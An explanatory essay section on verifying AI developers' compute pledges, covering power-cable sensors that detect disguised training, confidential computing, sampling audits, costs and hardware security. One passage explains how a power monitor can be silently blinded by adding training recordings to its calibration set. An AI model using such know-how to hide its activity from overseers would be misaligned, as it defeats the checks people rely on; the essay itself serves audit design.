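A chip's electricity use provides a separate way to check what it was doing. The chip's own power readings are weak evidence, because the operator controls the software that reports them and could replay readings from a different job. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They could distinguish between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings.

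They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The hardest to detect hid small updates among ordinary uses of the model. A detector that had not seen this method caught it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. The rate rose to at least 98% when they added a rule for detecting the brief dip in power during each update.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method closer to what an auditor would need. A monitor recorded the electrical pattern of work that the operator had declared, then checked for departures from it. On one H200 GPU running a small model, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

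However, the monitor was easy to sabotage. Kimpson had set its alarm threshold using 340 five-second recordings of permitted work. Adding 18 recordings of training to that set made the monitor miss the hidden training that most resembled permitted work, and nothing in its behaviour revealed the fault. An auditor would have to supervise the making of the original recordings and regularly test the monitor with hidden training.

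A sensor like this might catch a developer that recorded a safety test when it was training a product. It could not distinguish safety training from product training, because both can involve the same operations and draw the same power.

### Publishing only the total

An auditor could read the job records in confidence and publish the result. A developer that didn't want outsiders to read them could instead use Confidential Computing, secure hardware that runs an agreed program on encrypted data and releases only the answer. The program would add up the hours and report that 10% went to safety. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this technology with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

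A zero-knowledge proof would do the same with mathematics, by showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such proofs still require a lot of computation for AI work. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures the overhead for small-scale training and lists seven problems researchers must solve to make verifiable AI practical. But adding up job hours takes far less computation than training a model, so a proof about the total could become practical much sooner.

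### Checking the labels by sampling

Even if all this worked, people would still have to judge whether the jobs labelled "safety" were safety research. They could not read every record, but a small sample would catch substantial mislabelling. Suppose that 10% of the chip-hours labelled "safety" went to something else, and that the auditor draws 30 jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its hours. The chance that at least one of the 30 is mislabelled is:

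1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

Weighting the draw by hours makes a large difference. If the developer ran 1,000 safety jobs and all the mislabelled hours came from one large training run, a draw that gave every job an equal chance would find that run only 3% of the time. The auditor must also draw the jobs after the developer has committed to its records. Otherwise, the developer could correct the labels on the chosen jobs.

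A clean sample of 30 jobs is much weaker evidence against a small amount of mislabelling. If 2% of the hours were mislabelled, the sample would include a mislabelled job only about 45% of the time. The auditor would need to sample about 150 jobs to have a 95% chance of including one.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every mislabelled job they see. If they recognised only half, the 96% would fall to 79%. Reviewers might also disagree about work that improves both safety and capabilities.

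### What is ready and what it would cost

| Part of the system | State of the technology | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts from inspections and cloud bills | Usable now, according to Ansari | Each cloud company sees only its own chips |
| Secure hardware on AI chips | On sale, but Ansari found in April 2026 that it did not yet cover jobs spread across many chips | The largest training runs use thousands of chips |
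| Signed job records | Prototypes such as *AIBoMGen* | Keys that the developer cannot misuse |
| External power sensors | Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each tested one chip | No test on a large cluster |
| Compute meters built into chips | No working prototype, according to Ansari | New chips |

Ansari cites an estimate that built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Even if work had begun when OpenAI made its compute pledge, such meters would probably not be widespread before the pledge expires in July 2027.

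Add-on devices for existing chips might arrive sooner. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that one kind of secure add-on processor could be ready in under two years. They warned that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but said that physical inspections could often replace them.

Cost estimates are rough. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that would hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. For a complete system, Cankaya sets a target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. At $30,000 per chip, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, so the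 system would need to cost less than $300 million, and ideally less than $30 million. A human audit that examined compute records might cost $1 million or more.

### Security and confidentiality

Secure hardware has often failed. Baker and colleagues recount that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020. Intel later reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in a chip's circuits once the chip is made, and replacing four million AI chips would cost about $120 billion. Some of the software is immature too. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* warned against using a tool called AICert in production because it was still in development in August 2025.

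Developers would also worry about leaks, because a monitoring device inside a data centre could contain hidden functions for stealing models. Cankaya and colleagues address this by splitting the optical signal that carries the hashes, so the developer can see everything the verifier receives. Their system would also require the developer to store the data behind the hashes, including customers' conversations with its models, for as long as the agreement lasted. A check on the safety share could avoid storing this data, because it needs only the job records.

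### One company's promise instead of a treaty

Baker and colleagues designed their methods to work even against governments determined to hide violations. Scher and Thiergart assumed similar opponents, though they say many of the methods would also suit domestic regulation. A treaty inspector must consider that a government may have tampered with chips at the factory. An auditor checking a developer that buys its chips from Nvidia can usually trust the manufacturer, which removes some of the hardest technical problems. Google would need closer checking because it designs its own AI chips.

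Baker and colleagues note that an auditor who trusted the chips' built-in activity counters would not need external power sensors. Ansari recommends starting with these counters where companies cooperate, although they would be the easiest meters for a determined cheat to defeat.

An auditor may also have access to evidence that a treaty inspector would struggle to get. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's invoices are a second record of the total, and a court can order both companies to produce documents. Many employees would know if the list of chips was badly wrong.

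A company making a voluntary promise has more freedom than a state bound by a treaty. It can choose which data centres to include and leave the scheme when the numbers become embarrassing. It may also have little to lose by cheating. Cankaya borrows an idea from cryptography: cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If the only penalty for breaking a promise is some bad publicity, even a 96% chance of detection may not deter a company. Repeating the promise in a securities filing would increase the penalty.

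### What chips cannot show

The records cover only chips the auditor knows about, and a developer could move its product research to chips rented through a partner. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared chips out of their design's scope. To find such chips, an auditor would need contracts, invoices and employees willing to talk.

Chip-hours also measure effort rather than results. A developer could devote a full 10% of its compute to safety research and then ignore the findings when deciding whether to release a model.

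Attestation cannot verify most of the other levers. Chips hold no evidence about whether a director is independent, whether Anthropic's trustees would replace a director who ignored safety, or whether OpenAI's employees are afraid to speak.

Cryptographic commitments could still protect the documents that record how people used these levers. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sent a hash of its minutes to California's attorney general after each meeting, nobody could rewrite the minutes later without risking discovery. Anthropic could do the same with the private decisions that start its 30-day deadline for a risk analysis. But the committee could leave an awkward discussion out of its minutes.
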